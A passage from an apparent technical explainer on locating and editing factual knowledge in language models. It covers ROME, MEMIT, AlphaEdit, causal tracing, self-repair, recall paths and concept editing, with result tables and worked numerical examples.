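To test the edits, Meng and colleagues built CounterFact, a set of 21,919 false statements to insert, each with reworded prompts and prompts about similar subjects. If the edit concerns the Eiffel Tower, the similar subjects might include the Louvre, which the model should still place in Paris. The table shows results for GPT-2 XL on 7,500 of these edits, with ROME applied to layer 18.

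| Method | Overall score | New answer beats the true one | The same, reworded prompts | True answer still ahead for similar subjects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| no edit | 30.5 | 22.2% | 24.7% | 78.1% |
| knowledge-neuron edit | 35.6 | 28.7% | 28.0% | 72.9% |
| fine-tuning one layer | 65.1 | 100.0% | 87.9% | 40.4% |
| fine-tuning with a limit on weight changes | 66.9 | 99.1% | 48.7% | 70.3% |
| ROME | 89.2 | 100.0% | 96.4% | 75.4% |

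The second column of figures, efficacy, starts at 22.2% because GPT-2 XL already assigns a higher probability to the false answer than to the true one in that share of cases. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three percentages, which is low if any one of them is low.

Fine-tuning either also changed answers about similar subjects or often failed on reworded prompts. ROME largely avoided both problems. After its edits, the new answer was more probable than the true one by an average of 98 percentage points on the original prompt and 63 on reworded ones. In GPT-J, ROME's overall score was 91.5.

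The edits sometimes affected what the model wrote beyond the edited fact. After an edit that placed Liberty Island in Scotland, GPT-2 XL wrote that the island's surroundings included Loch Lomond. But after an edit that made Microsoft the developer of the video game Sonic Drift 2, it described the game as a standard for Microsoft Office. Fifteen volunteers compared texts from models edited with ROME and with limited fine-tuning. They were 1.8 times more likely to rate ROME's texts as more consistent with the new fact, but tended to rate them as less fluent.

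### A comparison of units or of recipes

The two methods differ in much more than the number of neurons they change, so these results don't show that a fact is easier to change in a whole layer than in a few neurons.

The knowledge-neuron edit uses gradient attribution to select at most about ten neurons, then adds scaled word vectors to their output vectors. If it adds the same vector to each neuron, its change to any one layer is also a rank-one matrix, with mostly zero columns. In that case, the methods make the same kind of update but choose its values differently.

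| | Knowledge-neuron edit | ROME |
|---|---|---|
| neurons changed | about ten or fewer | potentially all in one layer |
| direction added | based on word vectors | found by optimisation |
| size of the change | preset | just enough to produce v\* |
| basis for choosing the place | gradient attribution | causal tracing |

The knowledge-neuron method was also at a disadvantage because it was designed for BERT, and Meng and colleagues ran it on GPT-2 XL with the default settings of a public reimplementation. Its edits evidently changed the model in unintended ways, so the problem was not simply that they were too weak. They raised efficacy by 6.5 percentage points, but they lowered the score for similar subjects by 5.2 points and reduced a measure of how varied the model's text is much more than ROME did.

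The low efficacy can't be due only to the small number of neurons, because changing a single neuron is in principle enough to insert the new answer. Suppose we take v\* from ROME but change only neuron i, whose activation at the subject is k\*ᵢ. If k\*ᵢ isn't zero, adding (v\* − Wk\*)/k\*ᵢ to the neuron's output vector makes the layer produce exactly v\*.

The choice of neurons then mainly determines what happens to other subjects. Suppose three neurons have activations (2, 2, 1) for the Eiffel Tower and (2, 0, 0) for the Louvre. The Louvre receives all of the change if we edit only the first neuron, none if we edit only the second, and 4/9 if we edit all three using ROME's formula with C as the identity. A single neuron can therefore be a better or worse place for an edit than the whole layer, depending on how selective it is. Yona and colleagues found neurons in Qwen2.5-7B that respond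 selectively to one person or place, but these were much rarer in most of the other models they tested.

ROME clearly does better on CounterFact, but the two methods differ in more than which neurons they change, so the results don't show that facts are stored in whole layers rather than in single neurons. A fair comparison would use the same v\* for both methods and vary only which neurons may change.

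### Many facts at once

Meng and colleagues intended ROME as a research tool for editing one fact at a time. Their later method, MEMIT, can insert thousands of facts together. It solves a single least-squares problem for a batch of keys and values, and spreads the change over several layers. If the stream at "Needle" has to move by some vector to produce "Paris", each of five layers can add part of that vector, so no single matrix has to change as much. When MEMIT edits only one fact, it differs from ROME only in spreading the change over several layers.

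ROME writes an edited fact into one layer, and MEMIT spreads it across several. In both cases, the researcher chooses where the fact goes. Both methods work, so a model can use facts stored either way, but this doesn't show which way the model stored them during training.

Inserting many facts also makes interference a serious problem. AlphaEdit (2025) tries to prevent it by allowing only changes that preserve the layer's output for a sample of keys. In the two-neuron example, preserving the key (0, 1) still lets us change the first neuron's output vector. If we must also preserve (0.6, 0.8), no change is possible, because the two keys determine the whole matrix. Real layers have thousands of dimensions, but the same limit applies.

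Suresh and Hariharan (2026), in *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"*, tested how well this protection works. After 2,000 CounterFact edits to Llama 3 8B, the new answer was more probable than the original in 99% of cases, but the score for similar subjects fell from 89% to 69%. This doesn't contradict the mathematics, because the protection covers only the sampled keys and is approximate in practice even for those. When they continued editing, performance stayed stable up to 3,000 edits and declined after about 5,000.

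This is roughly what we would expect if many facts share the same weights, as in the associative memories described above. But it does not measure how many facts the layers can hold, because the edits add facts without adjusting the rest of the model to fit them, whereas training adjusts all the layers together.

### Does tracing predict where edits work?

Meng and colleagues tried ROME at different layers and tokens of GPT-2 XL. On average, the edits worked best at the last token of the subject and in the middle layers. Generalisation to reworded prompts peaked at layer 18, close to the peak in causal tracing. They took this as confirmation that tracing had found where the model stores facts.

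But both peaks are averages over many facts. If tracing locates individual facts, editing a layer should work best for the facts traced to it. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* tested this prediction on 652 facts that GPT-J completes correctly. ROME and MEMIT usually edit this model somewhere in layers 4 to 9, but for many of the facts, the tracing effect peaked elsewhere, such as in layers 1 to 3 or 16 to 20.

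The researchers edited each fact with ROME in nine different layers, one at a time. If P is the probability of the new answer before the edit and P′ its probability afterwards, the success of an edit is

rewrite score = (P′ − P) / (1 − P)

An edit that raises the probability from 0.02 to 0.51 achieves half of the possible increase and scores 0.5. The tracing measure is the share of the lost probability that returned when the feed-forward outputs of five neighbouring layers were restored, using the token with the largest effect.

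At layer 6, the usual choice for ROME in GPT-J, the correlation between the tracing effect and the rewrite score was −0.13, so edits at that layer were slightly less successful for the facts that tracing located there. At most other layers, the correlation was close to zero. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variance in the rewrite score, and adding the tracing effect raised this to 94.8%.

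These percentages are less informative than they look because ROME worked at almost every layer tested. The average rewrite score was 99% at layer 6 and above 96% at every other layer tested except the last. Most of the 94.7% must therefore come from the difference between the last layer and the others. Within a layer, nearly all the edits succeeded, so tracing had little variation to explain.

For reworded prompts, the choice of layer explained only 27.9% of the variance, which left plenty for tracing to explain, but adding the tracing effect explained just 2.4 percentage points more. The researchers also tested whether tracing explains so little because most facts are spread over many layers, so that any edit hits part of the fact. Even among the 74 facts with the most concentrated tracing effects, tracing added only 0.2 points to the variance explained in the rewrite score. They reached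 the same conclusion with GPT-2 XL, with a second dataset, and when they located facts by setting feed-forward outputs to zero instead of restoring them.

### Other kinds of edit

Replacing a fact might be a poor match for tracing, since tracing measures how a clean value brings back the true answer. The researchers therefore devised four more editing tasks and tried each with ROME, MEMIT, and fine-tuning of one layer or five. The last column shows the most that tracing added, across the four methods, to the variance already explained by the choice of layer.

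| Task | Aim of the edit | Most that tracing added (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Error Injection (the usual task) | make a false answer likely | 0.2 |
| Tracing Reversal | produce the answer the model gives when the subject is noisy | 1.5 |
| Fact Erasure | make the true answer less likely | 0.3 |
| Fact Amplification | make the true answer more likely | 1.1 |
| Fact Forcing | produce the true answer even though the subject is noisy | 3.2 |

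Perhaps the most surprising result is that tracing did not help with Fact Erasure either. An edit can insert a new answer without changing the old one, but we might expect erasing a fact to require finding it first. However, an edit can also make an answer less likely by adding something that counteracts it, so even a successful erasure need not happen where the model stored the fact.

Fact Forcing is the task most similar to causal tracing because it uses the same noisy input and target. Tracing helped most there, adding 2.7 points with fine-tuning of one layer and 3.2 with five. With ROME and MEMIT, it added less than one point. Amplifying a fact has the same target but a clean subject, so the researchers attribute the stronger relationship in Fact Forcing to the noise. Even in Fact Forcing, always editing an early-to-middle layer worked better than following the tracing results.

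They conclude that tracing shows where a run of the model carries information about the answer, whereas editing shows where a change to the weights can alter the answer. They suggest that edits succeed in so many places because the stream accumulates information over many layers, so a strong enough change in one layer may override what the others contribute. If several layers together add 3 to the logit of "Seattle" and an edit elsewhere adds 8 to the logit of "Paris", the answer changes even though the layers that supplied "Seattle" work as before. The old fact may therefore survive the edit.

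ROME's success across layers fits the conjecture by Meng and colleagues that any middle layer could store a given fact, but it doesn't show what any layer actually stores. A successful edit to one layer shows that changing that layer is enough to change the answer. To show that the layer is special, researchers would have to find that comparable edits to other layers work less well. In GPT-J, edits worked almost equally well in nearly every layer tested. Similarly, Wang and Veitch found that edits to random attention heads often worked as well as edits to selected ones.

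Causal tracing is still useful. It helped identify the last token of the subject as important, and ROME works better there than at other tokens. The problem is using the tracing result for an individual fact to choose which layer to edit.

### One layer for every fact

If each fact had its own best place for an edit, choosing the layer separately for each fact should work much better than using one layer for all of them. Datta, Liu and Chhabra (2026), in *Golden Layers and Where to Find Them*, compared these two approaches in three models with five sets of edits. Using a variant of ROME, they tried every layer for each fact to find the best one, then found the single layer that worked best on average, which they call a "golden layer". The table shows the rewrite accuracy for two of the five sets.

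| Model | CounterFact, best layer for each fact | CounterFact, one fixed layer | WikiBio, best layer for each fact | WikiBio, one fixed layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 100% | 98.7% | 89.0% | 82.6% |
| Llama 2 7B | 100% | 99.95% | 100% | 99.1% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 100% | 100% | 93.0% | 85.4% |

The difference between choosing a layer for each fact and using one fixed layer was not statistically significant in 6 of the 15 combinations of model and dataset. In the other nine, choosing a layer for each fact was significantly better, though usually by a small amount. The gaps were clearest on WikiBio, in GPT-2 XL and Gemma 3 12B. The comparison also favors choosing a layer for each fact, because the choice is made after testing every layer and so benefits from chance successes.

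The fixed layer that Datta and colleagues chose using a tenth of a dataset also did well on the rest. The best layers were similar across datasets, but their position varied from model to model. A good layer to edit therefore seems to depend more on the model than on the fact.

One possible explanation is that a model stores nearly all its facts in the same layer. Another is that the fixed layer is good for inserting facts, wherever the original facts were, because different subjects have distinct keys there and later layers can still use a new value. The tracing results for GPT-J favour the second explanation because they place facts at many different depths, although rewording the prompt alone can also shift a tracing peak.

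Editing a random layer was often enough to insert a new answer. On zsRE, a set of question-and-answer edits, random layers of Llama 2 7B gave a rewrite accuracy of 95.8%, compared with 96.3% for a carefully chosen layer. The choice of layer mattered more in GPT-2 XL, especially for reworded questions, where accuracy was 59% with random layers and 82% with the chosen one.

Datta and colleagues chose these layers by a gradient method that requires no trial edits. For each layer, they computed how the loss on the old answer changes with the layer's weights, and did the same for the new answer. They took the dot product of the two gradients, added up the results over many facts, and selected the layer with the highest total. A large dot product means the weights that strongly influence one answer also tend to influence the other.

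In GPT-2 XL, the layers chosen this way gave better overall results than those chosen by causal tracing in nearly every comparison, though the average gain was only about 2%. The gains were larger in Gemma 3 12B, where rewrite accuracy on WikiBio improved by as much as 19%. Tracing still did better than picking layers at random, so when averaged over many facts it can give some guidance about which layer of a model to edit, but it gives almost none for a particular fact.

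### Reversed facts and synonyms

The tests of ROME so far mostly check whether the new answer appears when the prompt names the same subject. Niu and colleagues tested whether an edit also carries over to statements that mean the same thing as the edited fact or follow from it. After they edited GPT-2 XL to change the capital of Canada from Ottawa to Rome, the model completed "The capital of Canada is" with "Rome", but it completed "Ottawa is the capital of" with "Canada" and "Rome is the capital of" with "Italy". They also replaced "dentist" with "lawyer" as the person to see about a toothache. The model then recommended a lawyer for a toothache but still recommended a dentist for tooth pain.

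They measured both problems on larger sets of edits. For symmetry, they edited facts about capitals and tested them in reverse. For synonyms, they changed a person's field of work and tested whether the model gave the matching occupation. For example, if an edit changes the philosopher Anaxagoras's field to linguistics, the model should also complete "Anaxagoras is a" with "linguist".

| Model | Relation edited | Success on the edited statement | Test | Success on the test |
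|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | field of work | 99.8% | synonym | 52.4% |
| GPT-2 XL | is the capital of | 96.4% | symmetry | 23.7% |
| GPT-2 XL | has as its capital | 99.8% | symmetry | 25.2% |
| LLaMA-2 7B | field of work | 100% | synonym | 58.4% |
| LLaMA-2 7B | is the capital of | 100% | symmetry | 33.4% |
| LLaMA-2 7B | has as its capital | 100% | symmetry | 33.6% |

The comparison includes no scores for the unedited models, so it is hard to know how much of the success on the tests comes from the edits. On CounterFact, the false answer was more probable than the true one in 22% of cases before any edit.

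The poor symmetry scores follow from how ROME works. An edit about Canada changes the layer's output for keys that resemble the key for "Canada". The prompt "Rome is the capital of" produces a key for "Rome", which may have little in common with the key for "Canada", so the edit has little effect. The old fact about Rome and Italy also competes with the new one. Meng and colleagues acknowledge that ROME's edits work in only one direction and that changing both directions requires two edits.

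The failure in the toothache example may have a similar cause, since "toothache" and "tooth pain" end in different tokens and can produce different keys. The field-of-work test is more informative about v\*, because the person's name stays the same and only the form of the answer changes. If v\* only promoted the word "linguistics", it would do little to help predict "linguist". The scores of 52% and 58% suggest that v\* may carry something more general than one word, but unreliably.

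Niu and colleagues also cite other researchers' tests of whether edits carry over to related questions. For example, if an edit changes a man's university from Trinity College to Harvard, the model's answer about where he studied should change from Dublin to Boston. Editing methods succeeded on about 50% of such questions, compared with about 90% of simple rewordings.

Niu and colleagues see these results as further support for their view that feed-forward layers hold patterns of word use rather than knowledge. The tests do show that a ROME edit changes less in the model than learning a new fact would change in a person. But they test an editing method, and the unedited model may represent its own facts differently. The model may also store "Canada's capital is Ottawa" and "Ottawa is the capital of Canada" as two separate associations. An edit to one should then leave the other alone, and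 a low symmetry score would not be evidence that the edit missed where the first was stored. Whether two such associations count as knowledge depends partly on how the word is defined.

Niu and colleagues agree with *Does Localization Inform Editing?* about causal tracing but reject one of its broader conclusions, that understanding a model's mechanisms better may not always help people change its behaviour. They think the edits fall short because researchers have focused too narrowly on feed-forward layers, and they expect a fuller account of the circuit, including attention, to give better control.

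The study of golden layers gives this view some support, because a measurement made inside the model helped to choose a better layer to edit. But that measurement predicts where an edit will succeed without explaining how the model recalls the fact. A more direct test would be to edit the feed-forward and attention components that help recall a fact, and check whether the change carries over to reversed statements and synonyms more often than an equally large change to other components does.

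## Several layers per fact, and backup routes

Rank-one editing can change a model's answer by altering one matrix, but the model uses many layers, at several positions in the text, to recall the original fact. Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023), in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, traced this recall in GPT-2 XL and GPT-J, using about 1,200 CounterFact prompts per model that the model completed correctly. A typical prompt would be "Beats Music is owned by", which should continue with "Apple".

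### From the subject to the answer

Only attention can carry information from "Beats Music" to the last token, "by", where the model makes its prediction. Geva and colleagues blocked this transfer with a method they call attention knockout. An attention head gives every earlier token a score, and softmax turns the scores into weights. Setting a token's score to minus infinity makes its weight zero, so the last token gets no information from it in that layer. Information could still get through in neighbouring layers, so the researchers blocked nine layers at a time in GPT-2 XL and five in GPT-J.

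When the last token couldn't read from the subject in the middle and upper layers, the probability of the model's answer fell by up to 60%. When it couldn't read from the other tokens, which express the relation, the probability fell by 35% to 45%, and the drop peaked in earlier layers. The last token therefore receives information about the relation before information about the subject, regardless of which comes first in the prompt.

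To see what information the prompt's last token could get from the subject, the researchers converted the stream at the subject's last token into a ranking of words after each layer. For "Iron Man", the top words at layer 40 of GPT-2 XL included "Marvel", "Avenger", "suit" and "Stark". The researchers then measured the share of the top 50 tokens, excluding common words, that also appeared in Wikipedia paragraphs about the subject. This share rose through the layers to nearly 50%, much higher than at other positions. It measures association rather than factual accuracy, and the top words for Sukarno, the first president of Indonesia, included "Jakarta" but also "Thailand" and "Bangkok".

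Setting the outputs of ten successive early feed-forward layers to zero at the subject's last token lowered this share by about 88%. Doing the same to attention lowered it by less than 30%. So in GPT-2 XL, early feed-forward layers add most of the associations to the subject's vector, a process Geva and colleagues call enrichment.

The last step is to extract one of the subject's many associations. The researchers counted an extraction whenever the top word of an attention layer's output at the last token matched the model's final answer. This happened in at least one layer for 68.2% of the prompts in GPT-2 XL, but for only 30.2% when the last token couldn't read from the subject. By the same measure, feed-forward layers at the last token produced the answer for 31.3% of prompts. Attention does more than copy the subject's leading association, since the right answer ranked around 1,000th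 on average in the subject's own vector at the moment of extraction.

Extraction also depends on the enrichment. It became up to 50% less frequent when attention received the subject's vectors from an early layer instead of the enriched ones.

Attention may hold some of the facts too. In 30.2% of the extractions in GPT-2 XL and 39.3% in GPT-J, the weights of some attention head linked one of the subject's tokens to the answer, meaning that the answer was among the ten words the head would promote most. This test is only approximate because it uses the original token vectors, not the enriched ones the head receives. But it means a fact can depend on early feed-forward layers for enrichment and on the weights of a later attention head for extraction.

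### Weak contributions that add up

Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda (2024), in *Summing Up The Facts*, examined the extraction step more closely in Pythia 2.8B, using 106 prompts such as "Fact: The Colosseum is in the country of". They split the answer's logit into the contributions of individual attention heads and feed-forward layers. A head's output is a weighted sum over the tokens it reads, so they could split each head's contribution further into the parts that come from the subject and from the relation.

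"Summing Up the Facts" finds four kinds of contribution at the last token of a prompt such as "The Colosseum is in the country of". Subject heads read from "Colosseum" and promote things associated with it, such as "Italy" and "Rome". Relation heads read from "country" and promote many countries, whatever the subject is. Mixed heads do both. The feed-forward layers at the last token also promote many countries, without favouring the right one.

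None of these has to be enough alone. Suppose that for the Eiffel Tower, subject heads add 2 to the logits of "France" and "Paris", and relation heads add 2 to the logits of "France" and "Italy". "France" then ranks first with 4, against 2 each for "Paris" and "Italy", although neither group of heads alone puts it ahead of both. Pythia's top three words after "The Eiffel Tower is in the country of" were "France", "Belgium" and "Paris", which shows traces of both groups. Subject heads can also promote irrelevant facts. Some still promote "basketball" when the prompt asks which country Michael Jordan is from.

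Over the whole dataset, subject heads supplied 18% of the answer's logit, relation heads 24%, mixed heads 27% and feed-forward layers 30%. The logit is measured relative to the average over all words, and the calculation leaves out several components that suppress the answer. Relation heads and feed-forward layers together supplied more than half of the logit, though they promote wrong countries about as much as the right one. A large contribution to "France" is therefore not evidence that a component carries information about where the Eiffel Tower is. A test that swaps one landmark for another would also mostly miss these two contributions, because they are about the same in both prompts.

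Chughtai and colleagues tested each group by removing its direct contribution to the logits. The table shows how much this raised the model's loss on the right answer for three of the relations.

| Relation | Subject heads removed | Relation heads removed | Mixed heads removed | Feed-forward layers removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| is in the country of | +250% | +710% | +375% | +207% |
| plays the sport of | +17% | +254% | +346% | +483% |
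| has the capital city of | +67% | +206% | +91% | +223% |

Every group matters, but their relative importance varies considerably between relations. The boundaries between the groups are also somewhat arbitrary and change with model size. In the larger Pythia 6.9B, some relation heads did favour the right answer. One head stopped doing so when the researchers prevented the relation's tokens from attending to the subject, so it had evidently relied on subject information that had already reached those tokens.

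This account may also help explain why training or editing a fact in one direction doesn't carry over to the reverse. A head that reads from "Canada" and promotes "Ottawa" doesn't help with a prompt that starts with "Ottawa". Chughtai and colleagues call their evidence for this explanation indirect.

### Self-repair

In the test above, Chughtai and colleagues removed only the direct contribution of each group, so later components still received its output. They did this because later components can make up for part of what an ordinary ablation removes. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) named this reaction after the monster that grew new heads when one was cut off.

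They ran 1,209 CounterFact prompts through a 32-layer, 7-billion-parameter version of Chinchilla, a Google DeepMind model. They measured each layer's direct and total effects at the last token. The direct effect is how much the layer's own output adds to the logit of the model's top answer. The total effect is how much that logit falls when they replace the layer's output with its output on another prompt and let all later layers respond to the change.

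For most layers and prompts, the total effect of removing a layer was smaller than the direct effect, even though removing a layer also deprives later layers of its output. In one example, after the researchers replaced the output of an attention layer, attention layer 20 promoted the answer more strongly than normal. Some late feed-forward layers, which normally lower the logit of the leading answer, lowered it less when the attention layers that promote the answer contributed less.

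To see how the two reactions combine, suppose an attention layer adds 3 to the answer's logit (all numbers here are invented). When we remove it, a later attention layer raises its own contribution from 0.5 to 1.3, and a feed-forward layer that normally subtracts 1.5 subtracts only 0.2. These changes add back 0.8 + 1.3 = 2.1, so the logit falls by only 0.9. Ablation would therefore measure less than a third of the layer's contribution in a normal run.

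These proportions are realistic. In the middle layers, where the reactions were strongest, they restored about 70% of the lost logit. At layer 23, a straight-line fit on the attention layer's direct effect explained 92% of the variance in the compensation for removing it.

At layer 23, almost all the compensation came from feed-forward layers suppressing the answer less, which doesn't require them to store the fact, so we can't conclude that the model has a second copy of 70% of its facts. Only the increased contribution from other attention layers looks like a backup, and it accounted for more of the compensation when the removed layer was earlier in the model. These experiments also cover only the last token, where the model assembles the answer, and not the enrichment of the subject.

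For early layers, the two measures disagree in the opposite direction. Removing an early layer had a large total effect, but its direct effect was close to zero, because early layers act mainly through later ones. Measuring only direct effects would miss the layers that do most of the enrichment.

It isn't clear why models can compensate for a removed layer, since nobody removes layers in normal use. One earlier suggestion was dropout, a training method that switches off random units, but McGrath and colleagues found this self-repair in a model trained without dropout. They speculate that training sometimes breaks parts of a network by accident, which would favour networks that still work when parts fail.

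Layers also counteract each other without any intervention. Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, compared the vectors that successive layers add to the stream, counting attention and feed-forward outputs together. In five of seven model families, including Llama 3, Gemma and Qwen2, neighbouring layers tended to add partly opposite vectors, mostly in the first two thirds of the model. The average cosine was about −0.2, which means that if the two vectors have the same length, the later layer cancels about a fifth of what the earlier one added.

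The later layer's correction grows roughly in proportion to the earlier layer's output, so removing the earlier layer also removes much of the correction. A layer's output therefore doesn't simply stay in the stream until the end. GPT-2 doesn't show this pattern, so results about how GPT-2 XL accumulates information may not hold for newer models.

### The layers that one fact needs

Several layers may enrich the subject, and Hochman and colleagues tested which of them a particular fact needs. They used 2,000 CounterFact prompts for each of two models, LLaMA 3.1 8B (32 layers) and Qwen3 8B (36 layers). Their example prompt is "The mother tongue of Angela Merkel is", and the answer is "German".

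They first looked for the layer after which the model no longer needs to process the name. Their "lock" operation takes the vectors at "Angela Merkel" after a given layer and uses them unchanged in all higher layers. Later tokens can still attend to these vectors. The necessary processing ends at the earliest layer where the model still outputs "German" after locking.

Some layers before that point may still be unnecessary. To test this, the researchers ran the same prompt with another name of the same type and token count, such as Bill Gates, for whom the answer is "English". A second operation, "isolate", passes Merkel's vectors only through a chosen list of layers. Each listed layer receives the output of the previous one on the list, while the layers in between receive the vectors for Gates. If the model still answers "German", it doesn't need those in-between layers to build Merkel's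 vector or to pass information about her to later tokens.

Testing every possible list would take far too long, so they used a greedy search. It starts from the original token vectors and jumps to the highest layer that still leads to the right answer. In the example, a jump to layer 5 gives "English", but a jump to layer 4 gives the right answer, "German", so layer 4 becomes the first layer of the path. The search then jumps as far as possible from the output of layer 4, to layer 8, and continues until locking the result gives the right answer.

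This search can't go beyond the layer found by locking, so the researchers ran it again without that limit to see whether deeper layers could do the same job.

| Average or share | LLaMA 3.1 8B | Qwen3 8B |
|---|---|---|
| layer at which the necessary processing ends | 4.61 | 7.97 |
| length of the main path | 5.91 | 7.97 |
| main paths that skip at least one layer | 33.1% | 78.6% |
| facts with a different path in the second search | 80.1% | 82.7% |
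| length of the alternative path | 9.47 | 10.47 |
| layer at which the alternative path ends | 13.93 | 18.06 |

The lengths count the original token vectors as one step, so the main paths contain about five layers in LLaMA and seven in Qwen. For most facts, no single layer was enough. The alternative paths were longer, went deeper, and skipped many more layers, about six on average in LLaMA and ten in Qwen.

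The vector at the end of a path doesn't always contain everything the model needs. When Hochman and colleagues supplied that vector to all higher layers but used the other person's vectors in the layers below, LLaMA answered correctly for 55.5% of the main paths and Qwen for 44%. In the remaining cases, later tokens also had to read from the name at an earlier stage. So only about half of these facts fit the view that attention reads a single enriched vector at the end.

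They also looked for a step at which the model identifies the person. They copied vectors from each path into a different prompt that would lead the model to repeat the person's name if the vector identified that person. The full name appeared for only 12.9% of the main paths in LLaMA and 9.1% in Qwen. The model may still identify the person in a form this test misses, as the selective neurons for particular people in Qwen2.5-7B would suggest.

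For 35.4% of the prompts in LLaMA and 32.8% in Qwen, the researchers could join the beginning of the main path to the end of the alternative one to form a further path that still gave the right answer. Their greedy search tries only a small fraction of the possible lists, so there are probably more paths than they found.

The search also doesn't establish that any one fact has two separate copies. An "alternative" path only has to differ from the main one, so the two may share a layer, and that layer could contain something essential to the fact. The alternative paths mostly used different, deeper layers, but this is a pattern across many facts and may not hold for each one.

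The unit is also a whole layer, attention and feed-forward parts together, so a path through layers 4 and 8 doesn't show that the feed-forward parts of those layers hold the fact. This matters especially for Qwen models, where Choe and colleagues found that early attention contributes more to recall than it does in GPT-style models.

The inserted vectors could also have affected the result, so the researchers repeated the search using Merkel's most recent vector for skipped layers instead of the other person's vectors. The average lengths hardly changed, but the alternative paths ended about three to four layers deeper. The number of layers a fact needs therefore seems more stable than their location.

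The model can use the alternative paths when someone reroutes its vectors, but Hochman and colleagues acknowledge that a normal run may never use them and that they may be remnants of training. Their result is strong evidence that a fact doesn't depend on one fixed set of layers, but weaker evidence that the model has backups ready for use.

### Old facts after an edit

If a fact can reach the answer by several routes, an edit to one layer may leave some of them intact. Two studies from 2026 tried to bring back the old answers after an edit.

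Holmov, Youssef and colleagues (2026), in *One Mask to Rule Them All*, used ROME and MEMIT to edit facts in GPT-2 XL, LLaMA 3.2 3B and Qwen2.5 7B. They trained a mask that sets a small share of the entries in an edited matrix to zero. The same mask had to work for thousands of edits, so it couldn't store a separate correction for each subject. On facts not used in training, the original answer was more probable than the edited one in at most 7% of cases before masking. Masking between 4.5% and 15.3% of the entries raised this to between 68% and 82%.

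The mask contains no information about whether a particular person was born in Paris or Rome, so the old answers must come from what remains of the model. The experiment doesn't show whether they come from other layers or from the unmasked part of the edited matrix.

One mask also works for surprisingly many subjects, perhaps partly because ROME's formula shifts every edit towards neurons that are usually quiet, so edits about unrelated subjects may alter many of the same output vectors. Applying the mask while ROME was making new edits cut ROME's success rate from 98% to 38%, so ROME evidently relies on the entries it masks.

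Holmov and colleagues conclude that an edit suppresses the old fact by attracting too much attention in later layers. In GPT-2 XL, the edited layer's contribution to the new answer was 35 times as large as its normal contribution to the original one. In later layers, attention contributed much more than before the edit, while the feed-forward layers behaved much as they had. But attention's contribution would also grow if the attention weights stayed the same and the subject vector carried a stronger signal. So the evidence that edits overpower the old answer is stronger than the evidence that they do so by attracting too much attention.

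The mask may also have repaired some general damage. ROME's edits raised GPT-2 XL's perplexity on ordinary text from 17.8 to 44.5 on average, and masking lowered it to 25.7. However, MEMIT's edits hardly changed the model's perplexity, and masking reversed most of those edits too.

Baser, Yeo and colleagues (2026), in *The Truth Beneath the Tokens*, recovered the answers models gave before editing, without changing any weights. Their method, MEMENTO, learns 16 vectors and places them in front of the prompt, as if they were extra words. They trained these vectors on 1,000 edited facts and tested them on 1,000 others, using three models and five editing methods, including MEMIT and AlphaEdit but not ROME. On average, the vectors restored the unedited model's top answer for 80% of the test facts. A version made of ordinary, typeable text tokens restored 49%.

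We might take this as evidence of a backup route, but the algebra of an edit allows a simpler explanation. MEMIT adds a change ΔW to a layer's original matrix W. For a key k, the edited layer's output is

(W + ΔW)k = Wk + ΔWk

The original matrix remains as one term of the sum. If the added vectors change the key so that ΔWk becomes small, the layer returns almost the same output as the unedited layer would for that key. The old fact could then come from the edited layer itself, even if the model had stored it nowhere else.

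Baser and colleagues found that the added vectors reduced the size of ΔWk by 64% to 87%, depending on the model. The reduction can't be the whole explanation, because it was about as large for facts that the method failed to recover.

The added vectors also improved recall in unedited models, raising the average share of correct answers from 36% to 55%, as judged by another language model. Part of the 80% may therefore reflect a general improvement in answering factual prompts, and not only the removal of an edit's influence. Baser and colleagues caution that recovering an answer doesn't establish that the fact is intact in any particular place inside the model.

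Both studies still suggest that these methods don't overwrite a fact, since enough of the original information survives to produce the old answer for most of the facts tested. This helps explain why edits often fail to change the answers to related questions, because the model may still use the old fact to answer them.

### How a backup affects each kind of test

The choice of unit matters when a fact has a backup. Suppose four neurons in a feed-forward layer each add 1 to the margin of "Seattle" over "Paris", the closest wrong answer. The rest of the network contributes −2, so the margin is +2. A later layer contributes nothing while the first layer works, but adds 3 when the whole first layer fails.

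| What one does | Margin | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| nothing | +2 | correct |
| remove one neuron | +1 | correct |
| remove the feed-forward layer | +1 | correct |
| remove the later layer | +2 | correct |
| remove both layers | −2 | wrong |
| add 5 to the logit of "Paris" somewhere else | −3 | wrong |

As in example A, removing neurons one at a time never changes the answer. Removing the whole feed-forward layer also lowers the margin by only 1, although the layer contributes 4 in a normal run. By this test, the layer matters no more than one of its neurons, and the later layer seems to have no role.

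The last row is the case described earlier, in which an edit elsewhere outweighs the layers that support "Seattle". Hochman and colleagues suggest another reason an edit can succeed even when it isn't made where causal tracing locates the fact. They think an edit works by changing a step the subject's vector has to go through, which may not be the step that retrieves the fact.

Causal tracing would find the feed-forward layer in this example, because restoring its output adds 4 to the margin. It would miss the backup because the later layer adds nothing in a normal run, so copying its output from that run changes nothing. The search by Hochman and colleagues can find such a layer because it passes the subject's vector into deeper layers and lets them compute something new.

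## Concepts, rules and broad skills

Editing a concept, unlike editing a single fact, should change many of a model's answers. For example, a model that adopts a new definition of "publisher" may have to stop calling Victoria University Press a publisher. *Editing Conceptual Knowledge for Large Language Models* (Wang, Mao and colleagues, 2024) tested whether changing a definition has this effect.

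### Editing a definition

The ConceptEdit dataset has 452 concepts and 8,767 instances of them. Each edit replaces the model's completion of "The definition of [concept] is" with the definition of another concept. For example, an edit can redefine a military person as someone who rides racehorses (a related concept, since both are kinds of person) or as a place where people live (an unrelated one).

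The researchers measured the effect on instances by asking the model, before and after the edit, whether each instance belongs to the category. A change from yes to no counts as +1 and a change from no to yes as −1. If 40 of 100 answers change to no and 5 change to yes, the score is 35%. The table shows results for LLaMA-2-7B-Chat with related replacements.

| Method | Tokens of the new definition predicted | Other definitions unchanged | Instance change |
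|---|---|---|---|
| fine-tuning one layer | 100.0% | 84.5% | 0.7% |
| ROME | 92.5% | 92.8% | 32.7% |
| MEMIT | 91.2% | 89.9% | 30.8% |
| new definition placed in the prompt | 89.2% | 76.9% | 3.8% |

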